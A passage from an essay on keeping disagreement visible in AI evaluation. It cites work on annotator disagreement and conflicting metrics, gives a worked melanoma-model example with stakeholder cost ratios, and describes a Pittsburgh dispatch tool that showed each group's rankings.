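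In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025), Sina Fazelpour and Will Fleisher warn that standard development practices often suppress differences of perspective, which can especially harm marginalised groups. Taking a majority vote among annotators is one example. They want developers to consider whose views to preserve and to document where people disagreed. Gordon Dai and Yunze Xiao go further in *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), arguing that developers should keep whole sets of conflicting metrics because the conflicts reflect real differences in values.

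If we apply the ten cost ratios from Ali and colleagues' trial to the melanoma models, all ten people would reject model A, which flags nobody, and model B, which raises 500 false alarms. Eight would choose D and two would choose C. The average ratio, about 11, selects D, but reporting only the average hides the two people who thought that missing eight melanomas was too many. Reporting the eight-to-two split would take one more line and would also show that everyone rejected A and B.

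Two objections to Dai and Xiao are that a developer with ten conflicting metrics can advertise whichever looks best, and that a hospital given all ten still wouldn't know what to buy. Fixing the list in advance and publishing every result would deal with the first problem. For the second, *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) proposes a compromise for speech systems, pairing every aggregate score with at least one evaluation in which affected people decide what counts as success and interpret the results.

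The Pittsburgh algorithm had already combined a single ranking with a way for dispatchers to see when volunteers or recipients disagreed with the staff. Next to each recommended organisation, the screen displayed its total points and how each group had ranked it. Participants liked this, and several asked to see each group's first choice as well. The dispatcher still made the final decision, and one staff member said she might use the group rankings to break a tie between two similar organisations but wouldn't rely on them alone.
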